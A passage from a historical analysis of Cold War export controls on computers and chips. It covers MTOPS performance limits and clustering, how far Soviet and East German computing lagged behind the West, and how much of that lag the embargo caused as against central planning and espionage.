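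GAO's point about the definition is serious, because if "uncontrollable" means that control would cost more than governments and firms are willing to pay, a government can make any computer uncontrollable by refusing to spend money on controlling it. GAO's witness agreed when a senator put this to him. Reinsch's reply about the market shows that fast computers became common, but not how easily a Russian weapons laboratory could have obtained one if the United States had tried harder to stop it.

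The two sides also asked different questions. GAO looked for foreign availability, meaning a foreign source that could supply comparable machines in quantity and without restrictions. It found that subsidiaries of American firms dominated the overseas market, and that Russia, China and India could not easily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from anyone else. Reinsch accepted that answer but thought GAO had asked the wrong question, because a weapons programme might need only ten machines. His staff had found foreign websites offering second-hand computers, many of them above 2,000 MTOPS.

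The Stanford researchers' 1998 follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that hardware controls were still viable "although much weaker than in the past". The researchers could find plenty of military applications, but it was getting harder to find one that was extremely important, that a country of concern was likely to pursue effectively, and that needed a computer the United States could still control.

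### Five ordinary computers

Another weakness of the limits was that a buyer could build a fast computer by connecting several slow ones to work on a problem together. Engineers call this clustering.

GAO rated a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip at 408.33 MTOPS. A Chinese military laboratory could not buy a single 2,500-MTOPS computer without a licence in 1998, but it could buy any number of these. If it linked five, their ratings would add up to

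5 × 408.33 = 2,041.65 MTOPS,

which is just over the 2,000 limit. Eighteen would take the total above 7,000.

This is simple addition, but the laboratory would not get five times the work out of five machines, because the computers have to exchange data and the slowest part can hold up the rest. How much this matters depends on the problem. The volunteers who broke a 56-bit code in the 1990s used thousands of computers, each of which could test its own share of the possible keys with little contact with the others. A simulation of an explosion is harder to divide, because what happens in one place depends on what has just happened next to it. GAO's witnesses said that specialists disagreed about how mature clustering was, and that even the Stanford researchers did not want the limits to be based on clustering alone.

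A buyer could also choose a computer designed for expansion. Reinsch said that adding processor boards could raise some machines from under 2,000 MTOPS, or even under 1,000, to 5,000 or 6,000. GAO suggested rating each computer at the highest level it could reach, or requiring manufacturers to modify exports so that nobody could upgrade them. The agencies it asked had no evidence that countries of concern had upgraded American machines in this way. But a year later, a House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that Chinese users were clustering lower-end machines to get more computing power.

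Reinsch told the senators that the argument "should be about the chips" rather than whole computers, and he showed them a new IBM processor smaller than his fingernail. The chip alone would run at well over 2,000 MTOPS, the level at which a Chinese or Russian military buyer needed a licence for a whole computer.

The limits then rose quickly. The figures below come from Goodman and colleagues, GAO, and McLoughlin and Fergusson.

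| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Sales covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Supercomputers, under the agreement with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Supercomputers, under the agreement with Japan |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for all | Russia, China and other third-tier countries |
| February 2000 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for all | The same countries |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 for all | The same countries |
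| January 2001 | 85,000 for all | The same countries |
| March 2002 | 190,000 for all | The same countries |

The 2002 limit was reportedly set after Intel's Itanium chip arrived. One Itanium rated 6,500 MTOPS, and a popular server that manufacturers wanted to sell had 32 of them and rated 190,000, exactly the new limit. By 2004 a new desktop computer rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, about the level at which the Stanford study had placed its two groups of military applications nine years earlier.

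President Clinton said in January 2001 he favoured ending these controls because no meaningful standard remained, but the law obliged him to keep them. In December 2005, Wassenaar Arrangement members agreed to replace MTOPS with a measure based on how many trillions of high-precision floating-point operations a computer can perform each second.

Today's US restrictions on AI chips still set limits by performance, but they rate the chip rather than the computer, as Reinsch had suggested, using a measure called total processing performance (TPP). A seller can therefore no longer get a powerful chip past the limits by putting it in a modest computer. Clustering remains a problem, because a buyer who cannot get a chip above the limit can try to link a larger number of permitted ones, although this requires more equipment and loses more time moving data between them.

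## How far behind the West were Soviet computers and microchips?

By the mid-1980s, Soviet computer technology was at least three years behind American technology in some fields and more than ten in others, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). In the early 1950s, Soviet engineers had built computers close to the best in the world, but they fell behind over the next fifteen years as American firms learned to make computers by the thousand.

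### Early Soviet designs

The MESM was the first Soviet computer to store its program in its own memory, as computers do today. It began running in 1951, two years after the EDSAC, an early British machine of this kind. No other country in continental Europe had yet built one (Goodman, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, 1979). In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production, with a factory repeatedly making the same model.

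The gap widened when computers began to use transistors, which are smaller and more reliable than vacuum tubes. The American firm Philco brought out the first large commercial computer with transistors in 1958. Around that time, Soviet factories were starting to make the M-20, a vacuum-tube machine for the armed forces and high-priority industries. Its transistorised version, the M-220, did not appear until late 1964. Goodman thinks the factories made perhaps 3,000 of the two models over some 15 years, whereas IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963.

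The best Soviet computer of the 1960s was the BESM-6. Until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. Sources disagree about how it compared with Western machines. According to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a popular history of Soviet computing, the fastest computers in the world, made by Control Data, were only a little over twice as fast. But Goodman rates the BESM-6's processor as comparable to Control Data's 3600 and much less powerful than its 6600, which came out in 1963–64. He adds that slow memory and unreliable equipment for storing, reading and printing data held the whole machine back.

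Sources disagree about when the BESM-6 appeared. Goodman dates factory production to 1965, but according to *A Tale of the Mirror World*, a popular history, its designers first switched one on in 1968. The Soviet Union built few of them. Goodman counts over 150 by 1977, and *A Tale of the Mirror World* gives a total of about 350 over 20 years.

### The decision to copy IBM

In the early 1960s, Soviet planners began to want computers for keeping records as well as for scientific calculation. For this they needed a compatible family, a range of small and large computers that can all run the same programs. Goodman gives the example of a small railway yard that uses a computer to track its wagons. If the yard outgrows the computer, it can move to a larger one in the same family without rewriting its programs.

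The first Soviet attempt was the Ural-10 series, three models that went into production in 1965. They were hard to program and poorly suited to record-keeping, and Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000 of them over at least seven years. IBM began making its System/360 family at almost the same time and had built more than 35,000 machines by 1970. Another Soviet family, announced in 1968, included models that used the System/360's instruction set, the basic commands a processor can carry out. Its designers hoped it would run IBM's programs, but they lacked experience and good enough circuits, and the attempt failed.

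By then Soviet officials had already decided to start a larger project called the Unified System, which became better known as Ryad, the Russian word for "row" or "series". The first official statement, in December 1967, implied that it would be a Soviet project, but in 1968 Moscow was pressing its east European allies to join.

The partners discussed whether to design their own computer or copy IBM's. An original design appealed to national pride, but East Germany had a strong case for the System/360, which its engineers were already copying. Customers in eastern Europe had been happy with imported IBM machines, and a compatible computer could run the vast amount of software that IBM and its customers had already written. The partners chose IBM's design, which committed them to some delay because they could not copy a machine until IBM had released it.

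Goodman describes Ryad as a functional duplication of the System/360. The computers carried out the same instructions as IBM's and could run its software, but the partners made them from different components and by different methods. The Ryad range was less uniform than IBM's because each country had some freedom over its designs. Hungary based its model on a small French computer, and Czechoslovakia modified a design of its own, so neither model was very compatible with the rest.

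Goodman still considers Ryad a real achievement. Before it, Soviet users often had to enter data on paper tape, or on cards that the reading machine might crush. Ryad gave them usable card readers, disk storage and printers that could print Russian text. The partners were satisfied enough to begin copying IBM's next family, the System/370, and by the end of 1978 they had prototypes of at least three models.

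### Minicomputers, Elbrus and chips

The same countries then began a joint range of minicomputers called SM, which were smaller and suited to more modest tasks. The range had four models by 1979. Goodman thought they were based on designs by the American firms Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC).

Soviet engineers developed the Elbrus series for large scientific calculations. The Elbrus-1 appears to have followed the design of an American mainframe, the Burroughs B7700. The CIA had known of an Elbrus-1 since about 1980 but evidently did not consider it a supercomputer, because in March 1985 the agency still expected the first Soviet supercomputer no earlier than that year.

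Soviet designers tried to make up for slow components by running many of them at once (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994, *High-Performance Computing*). Users also worked hard to write efficient programs. The Russian scientists who worked on that paper believed this had worked very well for high-priority work.

The components were slow because the Soviet chip industry, whose best-known centre was Zelenograd, outside Moscow, had trouble making complex chips. By late 1984 the CIA had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, the chip that contains a computer's central processor. It thought most were probably modelled on American ones, although Soviet engineers had adapted the designs to their own factories. They had also designed at least one chip, the K587, themselves.

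Many of the 20 types used bit-slicing, in which engineers build a processor from several chips that each handle only a few binary digits. Four chips that handle four digits each can make a 16-bit processor, for example. These simpler chips are easier to make, but the finished processor is larger, more expensive and less reliable than one that fits on a single chip. Soviet factories even used bit-slicing with a type of circuit for which Western and Japanese firms considered it uneconomic, and the CIA took this as a sign that the factories struggled to make anything more complex.

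### The gap in years

The table compares Western and Soviet dates for eight technologies. Goodman gives the dates for the first three, and the CIA gives those for supercomputers and memory chips. For the 8-bit microprocessor, *A Tale of the Mirror World* dates the American chip to 1974 and the Soviet one to 1977, but the CIA dates the Soviet one to 1978. Leading Soviet computer designers gave the forecast for the 32-bit microprocessor when they visited the United States in the summer of 1988, according to the news report *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*.

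| Technology | Western date | Soviet serial production | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transistorised computer | 1958 (Philco S-2000) | 1964 (M-220) | 6 |
| Compatible mainframe family | 1965 (IBM System/360) | 1972–73 (ES-1020, a Ryad model) | 7 to 8 |
| Medium or large computer with integrated circuits | 1965 (RCA Spectra 70/45) | 1972–73 | 7 to 8 |
| 8-bit microprocessor | 1974 (Intel 8080) | 1977 or 1978 (K580) | 3 to 4 |
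| Supercomputer | 1976 | 1985 at the earliest (forecast) | At least 9 |
| 256-kilobit memory chip | By 1984 | Late 1980s (forecast) | 3 to 5 |
| 32-bit microprocessor | 1984 | 1990 (forecast) | 6 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | – | – | About 10 |

The figure for disks and the 3 to 5 years for memory chips are the CIA's estimates for each category as a whole, not comparisons of particular products. Minicomputers are missing because Goodman does not say when factories began making the SM models. The gap in minicomputers was presumably at least three years, since the CIA thought the United States led by at least that much in every field of computer technology.

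The Soviet Union generally lagged less in chips than in disks or supercomputers. But the Intel 8080 was one of the chips it copied fastest. The CIA put the gap between Intel's more advanced 8086 and the Soviet K1810 of 1983 at six years, and the gap for some other microprocessors at seven.

### Why one figure misleads

The size of a gap depends on which events one compares. IBM began making the System/360 in 1965, and its Soviet counterpart, the ES-1020, could be dated in several ways:

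- In 1971, prototypes went on display in Bulgaria and Poland, a gap of six years.
- In January 1972, the Soviet press announced that production had begun, which makes the gap seven years. But the factory in Minsk made only a small batch at first, and within two months the machines were back there for redesign.
- By May 1973, the ES-1020 was said to be in production again, after eight years.

The largest of the seven Ryad models did not go into production until 1977, 12 years after IBM had started on its family.

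A customer who wanted a complete and reliable system had to wait even longer. In 1973, factories were taking orders for only about half of the printers, disk drives and other equipment meant to go with Ryad. Goodman thought in 1979 that the range as a whole still fell short of the System/360 in quality and reliability. Several thousand Ryads were in operation by then, far fewer than the 35,000 machines IBM had built by 1970.

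An early prototype can make a country look more advanced than it is. The first Soviet computer with integrated circuits, the small Nairi-3, appeared in 1968–69, three or four years after the American firm RCA had used them in a large commercial machine. Soviet engineers did not use them successfully in a medium-sized computer until 1972–73. The gap measured from the Nairi-3 is therefore about half the gap measured from the medium-sized Soviet computer.

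A factory's opening date can be just as misleading. In December 1976, a Japanese company handed over a new factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an expensive type that suited military systems because it resisted radiation and kept its data without power. The factory could in theory have made 180 million bits of memory in its first 18 months. According to the CIA, it made fewer than 8 million, less than 5 per cent of its capacity. The agency blamed poor Soviet metal, not the Japanese equipment. The Japanese company had meanwhile stopped making this kind of memory itself.

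### Good designs, few machines

The gap looks largest in output. *A Tale of the Mirror World* reports a January 1970 count of 5,500 working computers in the Soviet Union, 24,000 in western Europe and 62,500 in the United States. That year, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, noted that Soviet engineers had designed circuits far more advanced than any seen in Soviet computers. They could evidently produce good circuits in the laboratory years before factories could supply enough of them for ordinary use.

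Microprocessors widened the gap. One market analyst estimated that Western and Japanese firms shipped more than 60 million of them in 1983. The CIA had only fragmentary information about Soviet output but suspected it was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000 chips. *A Chip in the Curtain* (Wellman, 1989) reports that the United States had more than 38 million computers of all kinds in operation by the end of 1987. At the time, the Soviet official in charge of computer technology was calling for tens of thousands to be made each year.

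The Agat, the Soviet version of the Apple personal computer, shows why Soviet output stayed low even when engineers had a simple machine to copy. In the mid-1980s, the Soviet trade organisation for electronics quoted an American visitor $17,000 for one, about ten times what an Apple cost. A later report valued it at $5,000, still several times the price of a comparable Western machine. Wellman writes that the Soviet Union gave up mass-producing it because of high costs and poor quality.

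These shortages mattered less to the armed forces than to everyone else. The CIA believed the Soviet Union had enough computers for high-priority military and civilian projects that needed only a few machines, while factories, other users and the east European allies would have to wait. The total number of computers in the country therefore exaggerates the military gap, which COCOM's members cared about most.

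The date of the first delivery may instead understate the gap, because an army that wants to put a chip in thousands of missiles needs a factory that can supply thousands of good ones. In 1985 the CIA had reports that the Soviet armed forces were interested in microprocessors or developing uses for them, but no information that any particular Soviet weapon contained one. It expected to find such evidence eventually.

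### What officials estimated

Two U.S. Defense Department estimates of the gap in electronics are hard to reconcile. In 1978, Maurice Mountain of the department credited export controls with part of an American lead of about two to five years, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The department's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) put the Western lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and 4 to 6 years in 1985. The department attributed most of this narrowing to Western manufacturing equipment that the Soviet Union had acquired, much of it illegally.

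If the two estimates measured the same thing, the Soviet Union must have gained at least five years on the West between the mid-1970s and 1978, then gained no more by 1985. That seems unlikely, and the estimates more plausibly measured different things. Mountain may have compared the dates when similar products appeared, whereas the 1985 paper, which is largely about factory equipment, may have compared the ability to manufacture chips. But the department gave its figures without explaining how they were reached.

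The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology*, written in the same year, did explain its method. Using information available in November 1984, its analysts compared when American and Soviet manufacturers first delivered civilian products that did the same job. They put the Soviet Union four to six years behind in microprocessors and three to five years behind in memory chips. They couldn't account for quality and production volume, but said that doing so would lengthen the American lead by at least several years.

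The CIA's figure for microprocessors matches the Defense Department's figure for 1985, but the CIA's dates do not show the sharp improvement the department described. Intel released the first microprocessor in 1971, and the earliest Soviet one on the CIA's list dates from 1976, five years later. The gap was three or four years for the Intel 8080 and six for the 8086. The Soviet Union was about as far behind in the early 1980s as it had been in the mid-1970s, measured by when chips first appeared.

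Soviet chip manufacturing may still have improved. By the department's count, the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment over about ten years. This equipment could have helped it make more and better chips without producing its first copy of each design any sooner. Soon after Mountain gave his estimate, the CIA found that the Soviet Union had caught up faster than expected in using integrated circuits for military purposes, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The gap therefore seems likely to have narrowed somewhat, but a Western lead of 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s is hard to reconcile with the dates of actual chips.

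The officials who gave these figures also had an interest in them, and either figure could be used to argue for more controls. Mountain ran the controls, so a lead that they had helped to preserve suggested that his office was doing its job. The 1985 paper supported the case for tighter controls because it attributed the shrinking lead to equipment that had got past them. Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, used it to argue that the United States was "subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union" (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

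None of this shows that the figures were wrong, and the department did not claim that the Soviet Union was catching up everywhere. CNN Money (1985) reported that the Soviet Union was gaining on the West in six of the 20 technologies that the Pentagon considered most important militarily. Still, the CIA's estimates deserve more weight because the agency stated its method and its limits, and wrote the study as a secret paper, not to win a public argument. The study's main weakness was that the CIA had to judge military technology largely from civilian computers, in a country that kept much of its computer industry secret.

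Other estimates from 1985 put the Soviet Union 10 to 15 years behind in computers, according to Wellman. The CIA found a gap that large only in a few fields, such as disks. Wellman was mainly interested in how widely a society used computers, and by that standard the Soviet Union would have been much further behind than the date of its first 16-bit chip suggests.

The CIA expected the American lead to grow slightly overall through the rest of the 1980s, but said the Soviet Union might narrow particular gaps if it bought complete factories or detailed manufacturing know-how, or made a breakthrough in a field such as optical computing. The Defense Department also thought the gap in microelectronics might widen again. To copy one of the newest chips, a Soviet engineer would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together, and then master the complicated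 manufacturing process.

For chips, at least, these forecasts held up. In 1988, Soviet designers said they were two years from mass-producing 32-bit microprocessors, which American factories had already been making for four years. Goodman and colleagues reported in a paper for a December 1992 meeting, a year after the Soviet Union collapsed, that its chip industry still could not reliably mass-produce chips with features smaller than 1.5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). That technology allowed about 30,000 transistors on a chip, while American manufacturers could by then fit well over a million. Soviet and Russian factories had also not made a single-chip microprocessor as densely packed as Intel's 386, which Intel had already replaced with a newer chip in its own parallel computers.

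## How much of the Soviet lag was caused by the controls?

Soviet computing might have fallen behind without any embargo, so the size of the lag does not show how much of it the controls caused. Measuring their effect would require knowing how large the lag would have been if Western firms had been free to sell the Soviet Union any computer or chip-making machine it could pay for. Nobody can observe that, so all the evidence is indirect.

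In 1985 the Defense Department estimated that Western equipment accounted for most of the Soviet gain in microelectronics. If that was right, a watertight embargo would have left the Soviet Union further behind. But the estimate doesn't show how much of the lag the actual controls caused. Free trade might not have brought the Soviet Union much closer, since it was already getting a good deal of the equipment.

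Free trade would also have affected Soviet computer users and manufacturers differently. A research institute that could buy an IBM mainframe in 1970 would have had a better computer at once, provided the planners gave it the foreign currency, but the Minsk factory preparing to make the Soviet copy would have lost a customer. Free trade could therefore have narrowed the gap between the computers Soviets and Americans used while widening the gap between those they made.

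### How an embargo slows a chip factory

*Hard Then, Harder Now* cites the economist Philip Hanson, who studied how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology. He concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped delay Soviet progress. He was assessing military strength, which was COCOM's concern, rather than how widely offices used computers.

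The embargo could cause such a delay by withholding production equipment. A chip factory builds patterned layers on a disc of silicon in a long series of steps, many of which need their own machine. If COCOM's members withheld the machine that prints the patterns, Soviet engineers could spend years designing their own or keep using an older one that could not print such small features. If they kept the older one, better machines elsewhere in the factory would not make the chips more advanced.

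A country under export controls can buy a restricted machine covertly, but this is slow and expensive. The buyer has to find a middleman and pay him for the false papers and the risk. When the machine arrives, the manufacturer won't send an engineer to install it or supply spare parts. It is also hard to order a complete production line of compatible machines, because the buyer has to take what the smugglers can get.

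Soviet lobbying against the controls suggests that they imposed real costs. The American diplomat Merton, in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, thinks the strongest indirect evidence for the controls may be how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them. But a government may lobby hard against a modest cost, especially when the policy also singles it out as an enemy.

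The CIA gave the controls less credit than Hanson did. In a 1986 report that Merton cites, it put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind and said that imports of Western technology had narrowed the gap. It called export controls only "possibly" a factor and blamed Soviet production and management more. James Noren, a CIA economist, later wrote that the agency had been "consistently bearish" about the controls, because the United States often failed to get other countries to join in and the Soviet Union could usually find substitutes within its own bloc. The second reason is weaker for advanced chip-making equipment, since eastern Europe was behind in microelectronics too.

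### How the Soviet system slowed itself

Central planning gave managers little reason to adopt new technology. Gosplan, the state planning committee, worked out production targets, and managers were rewarded mainly for raising physical output, according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, part of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 study of East-West trade. Suppose a factory could make better circuits if it closed for two months to install new equipment. The manager would miss his annual target and get little credit for the better circuits, so he keeps the old equipment. In 1965 Premier Kosygin proposed judging factories mainly by their sales instead, but from 1971 the leadership went back to tightening central control.

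A manager who did want to innovate depended on suppliers with their own production targets. A chip factory, for example, needs small amounts of very pure chemicals, but a chemical plant with a target in tonnes has little reason to make them. If planners choose its suppliers, the chip factory cannot buy elsewhere. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats this lack of direct links between industries as one of the main obstacles to absorption, a country's ability to put acquired technology into reliable mass production and build on it.

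Soviet factories also had few civilian customers. In the West, offices and makers of consumer goods bought millions of chips. Those sales paid for new factories, and the volume gave engineers practice in finding faults. In the Soviet Union the armed forces had priority, and little of what they developed reached civilian industry. Wellman reports that the director of a Soviet institute said domestic microprocessors cost ten times as much as those made elsewhere. Some managers also had reason to dislike computers. Wellman gives the hypothetical example of a plastics plant manager who reports 12 per cent of his raw materials as unusable, keeps them as a private reserve, and fears that a computer system would expose him.

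According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the historian Chris Miller argues that copying then made the Soviet Union's delay permanent. By the time engineers have worked out a foreign chip's design and equipped a factory to make it, the original manufacturer is making a newer one. If this takes six years, even a country that copies perfectly will always be six years behind.

The Soviet Union could often buy Western technology openly, which makes these explanations easier to test. Between 1959 and 1963 it bought at least 50 complete chemical plants. Hanson found that such purchases left the industry dependent on the West instead of helping it learn to manage alone. Managers at one plant made their British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify the number of turns and the use of both hands.

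Merton gives a similar example. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many still unused years later, while 85 per cent of Soviet design offices copied drawings by hand onto tracing paper. Official fear of unauthorised copying may partly explain this, but that was a Soviet choice too. Small computers may be another case. American firms could freely export the IBM PC-XT from January 1985, yet in 1989 Wellman still found very little civilian use of modern computers in the Soviet Union. A shortage of foreign currency was probably part of the reason.

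The Soviet system could absorb foreign technology under some conditions, as it had in the 1930s. Between 1929 and 1932, Western firms designed and equipped huge factories in the Soviet Union. Most of the foreign engineers had left by the end of 1932, but until 1941 most Soviet industries increased production by installing and expanding these plants, according to *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*. Planning worked tolerably well when it meant building more of the same thing. A steelworks designed in 1930 was still useful in 1940, but a chip factory could be out of date within a few years.

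### Why the causes cannot be separated by percentages

Poor equipment and poor suppliers both spoil chips, and their effects multiply. If making a chip takes 100 steps, and each step spoils 1 per cent of the chips that reach it, about 37 per cent of the chips will work at the end (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

Now suppose that an embargo forces the factory to use poor equipment for 20 of the steps, each of which then spoils 5 per cent. Impure Soviet chemicals do the same to another 20. The share of working chips falls to

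0.99⁶⁰ × 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.07, or 7 per cent.

Lifting the embargo alone would raise this from 7 to 16 per cent, and so would better chemicals alone. Doing both would raise it to 37 per cent. Each remedy adds 9 percentage points by itself but the two together add 30, so no single figure for the embargo's share of the failure is correct.

The numbers are invented, but the Japanese-built memory factory in Yerevan was a real case of solving one problem without the other. It had good equipment but used poor Soviet metal.

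Western controls and Soviet policy may also have influenced each other. Cappiello points out that in 1967 the Soviet Council of Ministers voted to move resources from domestic computer research to foreign licences and hardware, within months of an American decision to license simple computer production lines for eastern Europe. In her account, relaxing the controls encouraged the Soviet Union to depend on Western technology, and the remaining controls then limited how much it could get. Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, later said that of the two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". The timing does not prove that the American decision led to the Soviet one, since IBM's designs and software were attractive anyway. But it suggests that a looser embargo might have increased Soviet engineers' dependence on Western technology without improving their own capabilities.

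### East Germany's megabit chip

East Germany made its chip industry a political priority. In 1977 its leaders learned that they were up to nine years behind in microelectronics, according to Marotz's DDR Museum article *GDR 1 megabit memory chip* (2021). They spent billions on research and used a very good intelligence service for industrial espionage. The country's first microprocessor, a copy of the Intel 8008, came out in 1978, six years after the original, according to the online encyclopaedia article *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*.

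In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of the optics firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi, East Germany's state security service, for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. The historian Kristie Macrakis used the Stasi's files to trace what followed, and *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) quotes her account. One source delivered a sample in June 1988, and on 3 September another delivered the technology for making the chip.

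On 12 September, officials presented East Germany's own 1-megabit chip to the Politburo, according to *Made in GDR* (Park, 2019). The technology delivered nine days earlier can hardly have contributed to the chip.

Western firms had been mass-producing equivalent chips for about two years, but East Germany was further behind than that, because the research centre in Dresden made its chip only in small quantities. Marotz writes that each one could store about 35 typewritten pages and would have cost about 100 times as much as a Western chip.

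The embargo probably contributed to that cost, because Dresden could not openly buy the best Western equipment or call in the firms that made it. But East Germany also had nothing like the world market that let a Western manufacturer spread the cost of a factory over millions of chips, and access to better equipment would not have created one.

Under free trade, East Germany might not have needed the programme. Marotz writes that the chip was meant partly to keep the country's machinery good enough to export. Machine builders could have used imported chips for that. So although the embargo did not stop the engineers from making the chip, it may have cost East Germany a large part of the billions it spent on microelectronics. But East Germany's leaders also wanted the country to become a world leader in computers, so they would probably have spent some of that money anyway.

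### What stolen technology was worth

The economists Glitz and Meyersson used a Stasi database to estimate how much East German industry benefited from stolen technology. The database listed 189,725 items that informants in the West supplied between 1968 and 1989, with keywords describing each one. They matched 151,627 of these items to one or more of 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

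They then calculated each sector's total factor productivity, which is how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital, and compared the two Germanies:

gap = ln(West German productivity ÷ East German productivity)

The average log productivity gap in 1989 was 1.06, so West German industry was about 2.9 times as productive as East German industry. The study tests whether the gap narrowed more over three years in sectors that had received more secret information relative to their output. It accounts for patents, the initial gap, lasting differences between sectors, and differences between years.

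The productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed more when the flow of information was larger. In the 2017 draft of the study, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much the flow varied) reduced the gap by 6.9 percentage points. *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), the think tank ITIF's summary of the published study, gives a figure of 7.3 points.

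The Stasi chose its targets, and if it spied hardest where it expected East Germany to fall behind, the spying would look less useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only the information they would expect informants already active in 1970 to supply. They also examined what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, probably in many cases because they had retired or changed jobs. Both methods gave larger effects than the original analysis. In 18 other developed countries, which had received none of the secrets, they found no clear link between the spying and productivity relative to West Germany's.

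In the published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without the spying, East German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower relative to West German productivity at the end of the Cold War. This agrees with the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), which puts productivity about 15 per cent higher with the spying than without it (1 ÷ (1 − 0.133) ≈ 1.15). The draft's figure was equivalent to about 6 per cent lower. The estimates are good evidence that the spying helped, but the figure more than doubled between versions, so they are poor evidence of exactly how much.

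East Germany fell further behind West Germany in electronics despite the spying. According to the draft, West German producers were 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. Without the spying, they would have been about 6.6 times as productive in 1989.

The embargo was in force throughout these years, so the study cannot measure its effect directly. But it shows that Western knowledge could help a planned economy that obtained it, so withholding such knowledge probably did the Soviet bloc at least some harm.

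Other results suggest that domestic limits mattered. The spying helped most in sectors already fairly close to West German productivity and had no clear effect where the gap was widest, presumably because engineers there could not use what they received. Sectors that received more secrets later applied for fewer patents, which suggests that stealing designs displaced original research. The secrets were also no more valuable in sectors where East Germany imported far less than West Germany. If a lack of trade was the main thing holding those sectors back, one might expect the secrets to help more there, although a stolen design may also be worth more to a factory that can import the machines to go with it.

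The data have weaknesses. The productivity figures are later reconstructions from a planned economy's records, and patents stand in for research spending, which nobody recorded consistently by sector. Most of the benefits came from a few items that the Stasi rated very valuable, but oddly, items it rated as low in value also appeared to help. East German spies also had an unusually easy target in a neighbouring country that spoke their language, so the Soviet Union may have gained less from each stolen document.

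### After the controls came off

The embargo may also have sheltered the Soviet computer industry, because it worked much like a ban on imports. A Soviet institute that could not buy an American supercomputer had to wait for a Soviet one, so its builders kept a customer they would probably have lost in open competition. If this protection mattered, Soviet manufacturers should have done worse when the controls ended.

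Events after 1989 fit this explanation and others equally well. COCOM had lifted its controls on most American computer exports by the end of 1991, and a year later Russian chip factories were still far behind. But a year was too little time to rebuild an industry, and the Soviet state, which had paid for the fastest computers, no longer existed.

*Soviet Advanced Technology* (Wolcott 1993), a dissertation on the institutes that designed those computers, quotes a Soviet engineer from 1991: "Everything has become more difficult now, but it wasn't any easier before". The engineer's budget, suppliers and protection from Western competitors were all disappearing at once, and an engineer in that position would have struggled to say which loss hurt most.

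East Germany opened up faster. In July 1990 it adopted the West German currency, and in October it became part of West Germany. Its firms could now buy Western equipment but also had to compete with Western manufacturers. Glitz and Meyersson think the investment in spying probably lost much of its value at that point. Western firms had decades of experience doing their own research, and eastern firms had just lost their main source of know-how.

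Hundreds of technology firms have since settled between Dresden and Chemnitz, and Park traces their success to the Politburo's 1986 decision to back microelectronics. If that is right, the region's engineers had useful skills that the old system wasted. But the embargo and central planning ended there within months of each other, so the region's later success cannot show which did more harm.

### What the controls explain

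The controls probably made the most difference to the supply of the fastest scientific computers. A weapons laboratory needed only one or two of them, and in the early 1980s only American and Japanese firms made them. A single permitted sale could have given a Soviet laboratory a machine that Soviet industry would not produce for years. The sale would not have helped Soviet factories make their own, because they lacked fast and reliable components.

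The controls and Soviet failings both held back Soviet chip-making, and the controls did so mainly by restricting manufacturing equipment. Even Maurice Mountain, the official who ran the controls, credited them in 1978 with only part of a lead of two to five years, so his estimate is a rough upper limit for that period. The controls' effect may have grown in the 1980s, as chip-making came to need more specialised equipment and COCOM tightened its rules. Soviet engineers took longer to copy the Intel 8086 than the earlier 8080, which fits a growing effect, but the 8086 was also a more complicated chip.

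The ten-year gap in magnetic disks is harder to explain. Disk drives require very precise manufacturing, so either a shortage of Western equipment or poor workmanship would have produced such a gap. The Yerevan main-memory factory, by contrast, was plainly a domestic failure, because its equipment had arrived legally and worked.

The controls explain less of the Soviet lag in software than in any other area, because programs are easy to copy and the Soviet bloc's Ryad computers could run IBM programs. Yet Wellman thinks software added to the Soviet Union's difficulties with computers.

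The effect of the controls also changed over time. COCOM's embargo was broadest in the early 1950s, but Soviet computer designs were then close to the best in the world, so the controls cannot have held back design much. The gap opened mainly in the 1960s, when the embargo was fairly narrow, so output targets, weak suppliers and the lack of a civilian market explain it better. The controls probably mattered more after 1980, when COCOM members had stopped granting exceptions and the Soviet Union had spent more than a decade copying Western designs.

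The controls may also account for more of the military lag than of the civilian one. The Soviet armed forces had priority for the best engineers and materials, so the failings of the planned economy hurt them less than other users, but the embargo still made Western equipment harder for them to get. This may be why Hanson, who was judging military capabilities, wrote "probably", while the CIA, which was judging a whole industry, wrote "possibly".

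## How did controlled technology reach the Soviet Union?

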